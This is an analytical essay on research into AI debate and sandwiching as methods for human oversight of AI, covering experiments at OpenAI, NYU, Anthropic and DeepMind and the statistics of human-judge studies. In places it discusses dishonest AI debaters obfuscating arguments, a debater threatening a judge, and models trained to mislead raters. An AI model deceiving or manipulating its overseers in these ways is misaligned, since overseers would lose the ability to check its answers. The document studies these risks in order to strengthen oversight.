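Irving pursued the computational problem at Google DeepMind. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) set out rules under which an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even if the dishonest debater does exponentially more. Its idealised judge, like the one in the 2018 paper, makes no mistakes that the debaters could exploit.

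In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving presented a protocol aimed at obfuscated arguments. One AI system, the prover, breaks an argument into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives a probability for each without having to find the flaw. They argued that honesty is the best strategy under this protocol even when both systems have similar computing power, provided the conclusion does not depend on arbitrarily small changes in the probabilities. Without this condition the method may not be useful, but they said it would still discourage dishonesty.

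In later online comments, Irving explained that the result also requires the two systems to share the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. A much stronger prover could still make arguments that the estimator had no defence against. The prover must also know how to answer the smaller claims correctly. So the theory makes obfuscation less of a threat in some settings, but does not show that it will not occur in practice.

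Alongside theoretical work, Irving hoped for more debate experiments with human participants and for datasets that probe obfuscated arguments, because he thought later oversight experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem. He also praised Barnes's high standard of success, which some of the later experiments lacked.

### Where the team went

The team also broke up, which could by itself explain why the experiments ended, whatever their results. The report from early 2020 names four main researchers. The December update names only Barnes and Christiano, and its acknowledgements mention Irving's feedback on drafts. By April 2021, Christiano had left OpenAI and was starting his own research organisation. Barnes was still at OpenAI but told Filan that she no longer worked on debate.

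By mid-2022, Irving was leading the scalable alignment team at DeepMind. He told the podcast host Greenberg (2024), in *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?*, that nobody who wrote the 2018 debate paper still worked at OpenAI. Christiano was at ARC, a research organisation, and Dario Amodei was at Anthropic. Irving started as a research director at UK AISI in April 2024, as he recounts in *Reflections on AISI*. He later co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit whose founders wrote in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* that no large organisation in AI alignment focused on theory.

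Staff turnover is a weak explanation for why the experiments stopped. They continued through 2020, with new contractors and a new web interface, after Irving was no longer one of the main researchers. Barnes gave up debate while still at OpenAI, and she told Filan that she and Christiano had become "sufficiently convinced" of the limitation to move on to other things. Turnover does help explain why OpenAI did not return to the questions about judges, because Irving, who had helped write them, was working elsewhere.

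In 2022, after moving to DeepMind, Irving told Filan that he was still working towards the full debate system, with long debates over many rounds. He now thought judges should be able to ask questions and say what they currently believed during a debate, instead of waiting until the end to give a verdict. His team at DeepMind had trained a language model called GopherCite to support its answers with quotations, partly because a debate needs facts that a judge can check. He was building the machine debaters that were always supposed to replace people under the 2019 plan.

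It is unclear whether social scientists took part, because neither report on the OpenAI experiments gives the researchers' training. According to the Future of Life Institute, which interviewed him, Irving has a doctorate in computer science. Barnes had previously been research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist. The end of the project is therefore not in itself evidence that social scientists left oversight research. Irving told Greenberg that he had started with theoretical schemes and then come to think the human side was complicated enough to need cognitive scientists.

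### Questions about judges that stayed open

The explanation that early results caused the drift fits OpenAI well. Barnes and Christiano gave this reason themselves in 2020, more than three years before any study in the sample used model judges. Human experiments also continued at New York University, where researchers were asking other questions. But Irving and Askell's questions in 2019 were mostly about judges, and the OpenAI experiments answered few of them.

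The first debate experiments made the most progress on whether limits on the debaters make debates easier to judge. Structured rounds and cross-examination are useful techniques, though neither report gives figures for how often judges were right with or without them. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work.

The team learned that crowdworkers judged poorly, but did not measure how well untrained people judge in general. In 2020 it recruited judges through the online service Positly and again got poor verdicts, so it wrote a screening test. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them. The filter was sensible, but Barnes and Christiano did not report whether people who passed judged debates better than people who failed, which researchers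 would need to know to pick good judges. They also did not report on training judges or on judging in teams. Because they mainly used physics questions, they could not show whether someone who judges well in one field also judges well in another.

These gaps make more sense given what Barnes and Christiano wanted from the experiments. They saw debate as a convenient way to study problems it shares with iterated amplification, a method in which a model learns to imitate a person who can pass parts of a task to earlier versions of the model. A debate needs only two debaters and a judge, while imitating amplification with people takes thirty people for a task split into thirty parts. Barnes said that they mostly did not expect developers to train AI systems with debate itself. The judge was part of the setup for finding deep problems in this family of methods.

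The researchers therefore assumed that judges would follow their instructions. Barnes told Filan that this might not hold when the debaters are trying to win. A debater might tell the judge that they will suffer horribly unless the judge chooses a particular answer, and if the judge gives in, the other rules are useless. She expected many alignment methods to need research on how real people behave in such situations.

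Systematic bias in human judgment is a further difficulty that better debaters alone cannot remove. Irving described debate as a fast way to evaluate a huge computation made up of many human judgments. If people make the same mistake throughout, the computation gives a wrong answer, and a perfectly played debate can reproduce it. Irving called this "a big issue". Konstantinos Voudouris of UK AISI has since found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit judges' systematic biases, according to a summary of his talk in *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026).

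## The cost, speed and noise of experiments with human judges

While OpenAI's researchers turned to theory, Samuel Bowman's group at New York University kept testing debate with people. It published three experiments in 2022 and 2023, all on reading comprehension, and debate helped the judges only in the third. The group described its recruitment, pay and mistakes in detail, so its work is a good test of whether experiments with human judges are too expensive, slow or noisy to be worth running.

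### Two studies in which debate did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked judges questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. Reading a story takes about 20 minutes, and the judges had 90 seconds. The time limit simulated a gap in expertise, because the people who wrote the arguments knew the whole story and the judges could only skim it. Fourteen freelance writers each defended a right answer or a plausible wrong one in up to 500 characters, with short quotations. They earned a 10-cent bonus when a judge chose a right answer they had defended and 50 cents for a wrong one, which is harder to defend.

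The judges, 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, saw the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with both quotations and arguments. On about half the questions, the wrong answer was one that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. Judges got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations, and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

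The published data covers 1,472 questions, with three judges per question in each condition, which makes about 13,000 verdicts. Judges earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents if they were right, so their pay came to roughly $6,000. The writers' fees and bonuses came to about the same. Neither estimate includes platform fees, pilots or the tests that applicants took.

In single-turn debate, neither side responds to the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They recruited judges on the freelancing site Upwork instead of Mechanical Turk to ensure that judges finished their batches of work. They hired 32 of 144 applicants and kept the 16 most accurate after a pilot. These judges had up to five minutes per verdict and were right 74.8% of the time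 without arguments and 72.2% with both rounds. The difference was not statistically significant, and a study with 16 judges is too small to rule out a small effect in either direction.

Bowman (2022), in *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, took the first study as very slight evidence that debate is hard to use in practice. He thought a single round of arguments would need an extremely careful judge, and that people under a time limit are not careful enough. He called the two-round experiment a quick follow-up, although it appeared six months after the first. Barnes replied that she had tried debates about long texts and did not expect them to work reliably. Human debaters often cannot say which words made them think a passage implies something, so they have no argument to offer the judge.

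### A positive result after nearly a year

Michael and colleagues changed the conditions that seemed to have hurt the earlier judges. Their judges saw only the quotations from the story that debaters chose to reveal. They could question the debaters after each round, had no time limit, and decided when to stop. All 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with experience of Jewish legal reasoning.

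Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. They needed an average of 2.7 rounds in debates and 4.0 in consultancies. By the end of a debate, judges had seen only about 3.5% of the story.

The percentages are consistent with 130 correct verdicts in the debates and 71 in the consultancies. A standard test on those counts gives p = 0.04, the figure that Michael and colleagues reported. This is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. One more wrong verdict among the debates would have raised it to about 0.06, above the usual limit of 0.05. When the team adjusted for differences between judges, p was 0.0487, still just below that limit.

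The study was also small for the effect it measured. If debate is ten points better, an experiment with groups of 154 and 96 verdicts has slightly less than an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Small studies that do reach significance tend to overestimate the effect, because overestimates are more likely to pass the test. The true advantage could easily be smaller than ten points.

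Another weakness is that the team began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy baseline only in June. By then the participants had months of practice at debate, while the judges were still learning how to question a consultant. This may have made debate look better than it is, although the result held when the team partially controlled for changes in the participants.

Pilots began in autumn 2022, and data collection ran from February to August 2023. Michael and colleagues wrote that getting from the pilots to final results took nearly a year because the design, engineering and logistics were complex. They had to build a website for the debates, hire debaters, and find times when several people could work at once. Including sessions with AI debaters, the 19 participants completed 413 debates and consultancies, or about 14 a week.

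### How many verdicts a comparison needs

A standard formula gives the number of verdicts that each method needs in a comparison:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the judges' true accuracies under the two methods. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The terms in square brackets measure how much single right-or-wrong verdicts vary by chance.

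Researchers need about 256 verdicts per method to tell 84% accuracy from 74% (7.84 × (0.1344 + 0.1924) / 0.1²). They need about 1,124 per method to tell 79% from 74%, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample. If a verdict takes 20 minutes, the verdicts for both methods take about 171 hours in the first case and 749 in the second.

These figures assume that every verdict is independent. In practice, researchers collect many verdicts from each judge, because finding and training judges is expensive. Some judges are consistently more accurate than others, so the twentieth verdict from one person adds less information than a first verdict from someone new. The usual correction multiplies the required number of verdicts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of verdicts per judge and ρ is the correlation between verdicts by the same judge. With 20 verdicts per judge and a correlation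 of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, which raises the requirement from 256 verdicts to about 500.

Researchers can recover some of this loss by having everyone judge under both methods, so that a judge's general ability affects the results for both equally. But some people may be particularly good at judging under one method, and researchers can't learn how common that is by collecting more verdicts from the same few people. Judges seem to have differed a good deal in ability, according to the statistical model that Michael and colleagues fitted. Under that model, a judge one standard deviation below average would be right in about 79% of human debates, and a judge one standard deviation above average in about 90%. That gap is as large as the difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy.

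Liu and colleagues avoided the problem of repeated verdicts by asking each participant to judge only one debate. They tested four kinds of manipulation, including jargon and needless length, which together shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the debater who used them (p = 0.002). The estimates for each kind ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant because each relied on only a fraction of the 369 judges. Based on the error margins, the study would have needed three to four times as many people to detect an effect of 8.6 points for each kind.

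### Where the noise comes from

Careless crowdworkers had spoiled OpenAI's trials on Mechanical Turk in 2019, but Parrish and colleagues found better workers on the same site. They gave 400 people a reading test, and 249 scored above 90%. During the experiment, about one task in ten was a catch trial with an obvious answer, and only 6.2% of workers did badly enough on these to lose access. But 21 of the 91 workers who answered a survey afterwards had decided to ignore the arguments for at least part of the experiment because they found them misleading.

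Online participants can now also ask a chatbot, so researchers may unknowingly collect a model's judgments instead of a person's. Recchia and colleagues told their participants not to use one. The mock-jury experiment behind *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explicitly banned AI use, but the researchers still rejected nine of 212 completed responses for signs of it.

Pay affects verdicts too. In the two-round study, Parrish and colleagues let judges abstain and first set the bonuses so that abstaining paid more unless a judge was at least 60% sure. The judges were too confident, and some explained that they did not like to appear indecisive. When the team raised the threshold to 75%, abstentions rose from about 7% to more than 20%. Of the three factors tested in the analysis of judges' confidence, only this change had a significant effect on its own; the arguments did not.

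Michael and colleagues used a more careful rule, scoring each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Judges did best by reporting what they really believed. They competed for places on a leaderboard, but their scores did not affect their hourly pay. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates but −1.24 in human consultancies, so on average they would have scored better by guessing than by talking to a consultant. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts in debates, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other.

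Judges' prior knowledge also adds noise. If a judge already knows the answer, an experiment cannot measure whether debate helps them. Made-up stories mostly solve this, and in 91% of debates Michael and colleagues' judges started out between 45% and 55% sure. But each person could judge only one question per story, which uses up material quickly. On real subjects, judges also learn as they go, so researchers must keep finding questions that are new to them. Michael and colleagues' experiment also left out strong prior opinions, so it provides little evidence about how debate would work on a politically charged question.

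The result also depends on how well the debaters lie. Judges in the AI consultancies did better when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suspected that training GPT-4 to be helpful and honest had made it a poor liar. Human consultants arguing for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. With GPT-4 arguing, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate showed no benefit, but that may only be because the model was a weak opponent. Even skilled human debaters missed useful evidence. The honest debater had done so in 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, though this is a rough guide at best because it covers only 24 debates.

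Better models may soon overturn a result like this. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) said that in February 2024, three months after his own paper, Khan and colleagues had got models to debate well enough for human judges to do better with debate than with consultancy. Economists also face delays. *When an AI Judges Your Work*, dated March 2026, reports an experiment run with OpenAI's models in November 2024. Delay does the most harm to claims about what AI debaters can do. Findings about how people judge should last longer, and Irving and Askell mainly wanted these.

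### Fewer verdicts and a higher standard

Barnes and Irving discussed how to design such experiments in the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's June 2025 post. Like Irving, Barnes wanted more experiments with people, but she wanted well-trained, well-informed judges who engage deeply with each debate. She proposed the test "did it get the correct answer with very high reliability", rather than whether a method beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. She argued that a comparison with a baseline needs a large sample, so each example has to be "cheap / shallow".

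Irving largely agreed, and replied that getting the design right was essential if people were to run more human experiments and learn from them. He had recently made the same point about high standards to his colleague Jacob Pfau, and he wanted Barnes and Pfau to discuss the design in detail. Pfau had his own idea for testing obfuscation. Debaters would see a mathematical proof that the judge could not, and would argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. They would have to rely on their sense of what makes a proof natural, which is hard to break into steps that a judge can check.

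The arithmetic partly supports Barnes. If judges get 29 verdicts in a row right, researchers can be 95% confident that the method is right more than 90% of the time. Even at an hour per verdict, that takes 29 hours of judging, compared with the 171 hours needed to detect a ten-point difference. Failures are also more useful under this standard, because a single debate that a liar wins may reveal a fault in the rules.

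But a high standard soon becomes expensive. To show 99% reliability, researchers would need 299 correct verdicts in a row. A method that is right 97% of the time would fail the 29-verdict test more often than it passed. Without a baseline, researchers cannot tell whether the debate helped or the judges would have found the answers alone. OpenAI's team had dealt with this by choosing judges who got an easy physics problem wrong.

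Michael and colleagues counted 84% accuracy as a success because it beat consultancy, but it fails the OpenAI team's criterion of more than 90%. That criterion may have been nearly impossible to meet with Michael and colleagues' questions, since some had doubtful answers and the researchers estimated that even an ideal judge would reach only about 92.5%. Each judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time in human debates, which suggests that choosing judges carefully, as Barnes wanted, could matter as much as choosing the method.

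The exchange shows that the large samples result from the question researchers choose to ask, but not that the long delays do. Barnes and her colleagues followed something close to her approach at OpenAI, and the work still took more than a year. At New York University, the team spent most of the year designing and organising the experiment, and would have had to train debaters and build a website even if they had wanted only 29 excellent verdicts. Barnes's design requires fewer verdicts, but it still requires skilled debaters, who take time to find and train.

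Barnes also thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her earlier work at OpenAI had used the wrong tactics, and could have found arguments with several independent lines of evidence. If so, some of debate's apparent weakness was due to the debaters' lack of skill, which neither a bigger sample nor a higher standard would have revealed.

### Whether cost is the real constraint

Researchers who study people routinely run experiments of this size. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) recruited 1,395 people through Prolific to play an auction game against a human or a machine, and collected the data in six weeks. *From Text to Trust* (2025) had 844 people each make 15 predictions with help from an AI system, for a total of more than 12,000 decisions. Recruitment can start almost at once. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* began recruiting eight hours after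 registering its plan. Oversight experiments have reached this size too. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* collected 448 consultancy sessions and 448 debate sessions, well over the 256 per method in the calculation above.

The table gives rough payments to participants, calculated from the reported pay and times. These figures exclude platform fees, which added another third in the mock-jury experiment.

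| Experiment | Participants | Time | Approximate pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 400, of whom 31 excluded | 15 minutes each | $2,000 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 68, of whom 51 judged debates | 896 sessions of about 11 minutes | $2,600 |
| *From Text to Trust* | 844 | 9 minutes each | $1,100 |
| *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* | 212 | 48 minutes each | $2,000 |
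| *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* | 1,395 | 17 minutes each | £4,500 |

The comparison makes human-judge experiments look somewhat better than they are, because the tasks in the cheapest studies are very short. The 15 predictions in *From Text to Trust* took nine minutes, or about 37 seconds each, which is hardly enough time to weigh a long argument. Longer tasks are harder to run. Recchia and colleagues planned a first wave of 70 people for their second study, and three did not finish. Before the second wave, the researchers made unplanned changes to the procedure and the bonuses.

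Cheap recruitment can also weaken a comparison. The 51 debate judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* were the participants who had shown the most thoughtful engagement and reasoning in the consultancies, so an unadjusted comparison of the two phases would be between a selected group and an unselected one.

Even so, the sums are small. At $16 an hour, the 749 hours needed to detect a five-point difference cost about $12,000, or $16,000 with a one-third fee. Human debaters would add at least 1,100 hours, even if they worked only while the judge did and somebody else had chosen and prepared the questions. A company that trains large AI models can easily afford this, and it already pays people to compare outputs for RLHF. Universities have much less money, yet in the sample of studies since June 2025, they and independent groups were the ones that kept using human judges.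 If cost were the main obstacle, universities should have given them up first.

Money matters more when researchers want to train AI debaters instead of only testing them. Michael said in 2024 that making debate competitive would probably take many people in the loop and as much investment as developers put into RLHF. He thought organisations with a lot of resources were best placed to do it. This makes expense a less convincing explanation for the labs' choices, since they could afford it.

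The bigger drawback is the time these experiments take researchers. Someone at a lab who spends a year on one experiment with people could have run many experiments on models instead, and model judges, whatever their validity, can give thousands of verdicts without recruitment or training. Michael and colleagues expected that once AI debaters worked, improving the rules of debate would be "much faster and easier than with human debaters". They still wanted skilled people to judge, so that a model could learn from their verdicts and researchers could keep checking it. But a researcher who replaces human debaters to save time has the same reason to replace human judges.

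Cost and delay therefore explain the shortage of human-judge experiments only when those experiments are compared with something quicker. They explain the shortage of experiments with human debaters, which are slow whatever the sample size, better than the shortage of experiments like the one by Liu and colleagues, in which models write the debates and people only judge them. A lab could run that second kind for a few thousand dollars, and several of Irving and Askell's questions, such as whether training improves judges or whether teams do better than individuals, could be answered for little more.

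## Sandwiching studies run with non-expert participants

AI labs did run some experiments in which models gave the explanations and people only judged. Most used sandwiching or a similar design, which needs no human debaters. Cotra (2021) proposed sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research.

### Cotra's design

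Cotra's main example was health advice. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had absorbed a vast amount of text about symptoms and treatments, and she thought it could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit. But when someone asked it a medical question, it tended to write like a random internet user. Cotra wanted to find out how people who know less than the model can get its best advice out of it, and how they can tell whether they have succeeded. The experiment has four steps:

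1. Researchers pick a task with no simple automatic score, on which the model can do better than one group of people but worse than another.
2. Experts train the model with their own demonstrations and feedback, which sets a standard.
3. Non-experts try to bring the model to the same standard by some other method.
4. The researchers compare the two results.

In one example, the experts are software engineers and the non-experts cannot code. In another, the task is translating between English and French, and the non-experts know only one of the languages.

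In this version, the experts score answers and train the model that serves as the standard, but they must not help the non-experts. When a commenter wrote that the experts and their data should be completely absent from the training process, Cotra agreed and said she should have emphasised this more. Otherwise, researchers would learn little from the experiment about subjects that have no experts.

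The design can only detect errors that the experts would notice. If experts and non-experts share a mistaken belief, a model that repeats it is graded as correct. Once a model is better than every expert, nobody can provide the standard for grading its answers. Cotra expected that a method which had worked in several subjects, for people at several levels of ability, would probably keep working slightly beyond that point. Irving and Askell had worried about a similar step, from questions with known answers to questions without them.

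### A human experiment for machine-learning researchers

Cotra wrote that a project without human participants probably did not count as an example of her idea, because a task that a model can learn without human feedback or demonstrations is too easy to specify. But suitable participants were much easier to find than debaters. Non-experts only have to know less than the model, and most crowdworkers do on most specialised subjects. Nobody has to practise defending false answers, because the model makes its own mistakes. One commenter suggested turning capable people into non-experts by giving them too little time or withholding some of the facts, and Parrish and colleagues used a time limit in this way in 2022.

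Cotra expected the daily work to mix software and machine-learning engineering, dealing with human contractors, and common-sense problem solving. She guessed that a strong generalist with a software background could retrain and start contributing within 6 to 12 months. She did not list study design among the skills, though she expected success to depend on how researchers choose the judges, how much training and practice the judges get, and how researchers word the questions and combine the answers. Irving and Askell had put nearly the same points to social scientists as open questions, but Cotra treated them as practical know-how that engineers would build up as they worked.

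The design also suited the labs. Cotra noted that such work had only just become possible, and mostly inside companies. Her closest example was OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts, which Paul Christiano had led. A commenter from OpenAI said the proposal was similar to what the company was already doing, largely because of Christiano's influence. Sandwiching was therefore partly a continuation of work at OpenAI, which had also run the first debate experiments.

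### Anthropic's first trial

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* describes the first attempt to carry out Cotra's proposal, made in 2022 by Samuel Bowman and his co-authors at Anthropic. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU contains exam questions from high-school to professional level, many of which need specialised knowledge, and QuALITY asks about long stories. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, as in Parrish and colleagues' two-round study, so they could not read the whole story.

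The team simplified the design by letting participants talk to the model but not train it, and by using existing answer keys instead of experts.

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited, trained and paid ten people, five for each task. The team left out the results of one person in each group who scored higher without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) than the model, because the design needs people who know less than the model. The remaining eight answered 100 questions with the model's help and then another 100 without it. Anthropic had trained the 52-billion-parameter model to be a helpful assistant.

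| Who answered | MMLU exam questions | Timed QuALITY questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people, no model | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

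People working with the model far outperformed both the model alone and their own unaided efforts. They reported sensible ways of checking it, such as asking for background facts before asking for an answer, putting each answer choice to it as a separate true-or-false question, and restarting the conversation between these questions. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up. They came to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

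Participants using the model still accepted some false claims that sounded plausible. When their combined vote had the highest confidence the scale allowed (99%), it was right on 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the story questions. The team did not think the method was good enough for high-stakes use.

The results are also less certain than they look. Four people together gave 400 verdicts in each condition, but if verdicts by the same person correlate at 0.05, they provide only about as much information as 67 independent ones. Participants answered different samples of questions with and without the model, so one set may have been harder. They also saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn which strategies worked. This feedback would be unavailable if the true answers were unknown, and the team listed it among the study's limitations.

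### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

Bowman shared the data with Recchia and colleagues, who looked at what participants did before giving right and wrong answers. On the exam questions, participants sent the model 4.5 messages on average before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a second set of data from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If careful questioning had produced the gain, longer conversations should have led to more right answers.

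Recchia and colleagues suggested that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This simple strategy can beat both the person and the model. Suppose a person knows a share k of the answers and guesses among the four choices on the others. Without help, they are right on k + 0.25(1 − k) of the questions, so a score of 57.2% means that k is about 43%. If they accept the model's answer to the other 57%, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, their total is

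0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756, or 75.6%.

The participants scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that people always recognize when they know the answer and that the model does no worse on questions they find hard. But the calculation shows that the whole gain on MMLU could have happened without anyone catching the model in a mistake.

On the story questions, the same calculation gives 72.0%, nearly five points below the participants' 76.8%. Recchia and colleagues also found no relationship on these questions between conversation length and whether the answer was right. Participants could check the model's quotations against the story, so some real oversight probably took place.

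The evidence from conversation length is only suggestive, because hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, even when people question the model well. Recchia and colleagues claimed only that the strategy may explain some of the gain. If it does, the gain should shrink as models learn more, since there will be fewer questions that people can answer and the model cannot.

### Two experiments with less prior knowledge

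In their own studies, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that most people cannot answer, on medicine, contract law, evidence law and the invented language Lojban. Each of the 192 participants in the first study answered four two-choice questions and said how sure they were, both before and after talking to an OpenAI model. When asked directly, the model was right on three of each person's four questions, so anyone who always accepted its answer would have scored 75%. Participants scored about 55% before the conversation and 71% after it, and the second score was significantly worse than always accepting the model's answer (p = 0.007).

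Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers first, much like a one-round debate. This did not raise their overall accuracy, but it made them move less towards the model's answer. In an exploratory analysis, they were also right more often when the model was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant answered correctly although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by probing the model in different ways, or both. That is good oversight, but Recchia and colleagues warned that it might fail against a model that deceives competently or one whose false beliefs are consistent.

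The second study used open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. The 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Ten other people researched the questions without AI and also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

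After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. They suggested that finding support for any part of an answer may have made people surer of all of it. Irving and Askell wanted to study this kind of systematic human error.

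These results do not show that better methods would fail, since experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's research questions were likely to guide a non-expert well. Careful work with non-experts can also be expensive. The freelancers earned $17.50 a question, or about $90,000 in total before bonuses, many times the cost of the short online experiments described earlier. Open Philanthropy funded the research.

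### Model-written critiques at OpenAI

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested a narrower kind of help at OpenAI. It trained a model to point out flaws in summaries, and paid labellers found about 50% more flaws with its help. On summaries that people had deliberately written to mislead, the model helped labellers find the intended flaw 50% more often. The second result is better evidence about oversight, because the experimenters knew what the flaw was. Long Ouyang, who had worked on OpenAI's debate experiments in 2019, co-wrote the paper.

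The method assumes, as debate does, that checking a criticism is easier than finding the flaw. It also needs the model to mention the flaws it can detect. Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend of larger models closing the gap between recognising a bad answer and explaining what was wrong with it. An evaluator who relies on the critiques would miss any flaw the model recognises but does not explain.

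In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to code with a model called CriticGPT. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that people working with it could not do better than the model alone. This result looks more like that of Recchia and colleagues' first study than that of Anthropic's.

People may do much worse with a model that training has made persuasive, like those in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, than with one that just makes mistakes. Success in a sandwiching study with an ordinary assistant may therefore not carry over to a persuasive one.

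### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan for safety research, warned that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI assistant, which could cancel the benefit of having a person check the answer. Jain and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, studied this problem in a series of experiments.

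Raters from Prolific judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. High-quality raters had already labeled the 1,918 sentences. An AI fact-checker that could search the web was right 87.7% of the time. The 475 people in the first round were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. This was a sandwiching study, though it wasn't called one, because the AI was more accurate than the participants and more careful people supplied the correct answers.

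The fact-checking model was least accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to the raters and leaving the rest to the model raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of showing raters the fact-checker's work. When raters saw its verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence, they did better where it was right but worse where it was wrong, because they trusted it too much. Only showing raters just the search results and selected quotations significantly improved average accuracy, to 73.3% from 69.3% with no help. Another method showed raters two reports arguing for opposite verdicts, a rare case of a lab testing debate with human judges after 2020. This did not help, and Jain and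 colleagues thought raters may have ignored both reports.

Combining the model's confident verdicts with those of raters who saw the quotations gave 91.3%, the best result in the paper, but the evidence that the quotations caused the improvement is weak. If none of the nine kinds of help had worked, there would still have been roughly a one in five chance that at least one gave a result as strong as p = 0.023. The raters behind the 91.3% also worked later than the unassisted raters behind the 89.3%, and some had taken part before. Unassisted raters improved with practice, from 75.1% to 82.7% by the last round, and the quotations then no longer gave a significant benefit over a group working without help at the same time. Jain and colleagues concluded that practised raters needed different help, but practice or chance may also have produced much of the original gain.

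### Whether the labs lost the experiments or the expertise

The first human experiments ended before sandwiching was proposed. Barnes and Christiano turned to theory and machine learning in December 2020, and Cotra's proposal appeared the following year. All the studies in this section had human participants, and labs ran most of them, so sandwiching did not remove human subjects from the field. Jain and colleagues' paper is an exception to the earlier sample, in which every study with human judges since June 2025 came from a university or an independent group.

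Sandwiching studies took up part of Irving and Askell's 2019 programme under another name, and Recchia and colleagues say that Irving and Askell anticipated the design. The studies ask how well untrained people judge, whether combined votes do better than individuals, and which kinds of question people answer well. They dropped the human debaters, whom Irving and Askell had always meant to replace with machines, and paid less attention to finding and training good judges. Anthropic had to exclude its two best participants, who were the kind of people Irving and Askell had hoped to find.

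The labs' use of expertise changed more than their use of human subjects. Bowman led the Anthropic study and did most of the experimental work, a colleague built the website, and Surge AI managed the participants. Askell, who had made the case for social scientists in 2019, is listed as an author only for helping to build models or infrastructure. Irving gave feedback. The original plan was for social scientists to select, train and check the judges, but in this study a machine-learning researcher and a contractor divided that work.

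An experimental psychologist would probably have changed several things about the study:

- Participants would have given an answer before talking to the model, to show what they already knew.
- Half of them would have worked without the model first. Everyone used the model first, and the team argued that any learning would then make the gain look smaller, but tired participants would make it look bigger.
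- A screening test would have excluded people who knew too much before the experiment, so that the team did not have to drop their results afterwards.
- The team would have compared participants with someone who simply answers what they know and defers on the rest.

Machine-learning researchers could have made these changes too. A year later, Michael and colleagues, from Bowman's group at New York University, recorded their judges' initial beliefs. The Anthropic team called its study a proof of concept and gave six reasons for caution, including the excluded participants. None of the six concerned what participants already knew, the main problem Recchia and colleagues found in their reanalysis. The team had cited research on how people make decisions with AI, including a finding that explanations often make people trust it too much. A specialist in that research would have been more likely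 to see the problem beforehand.

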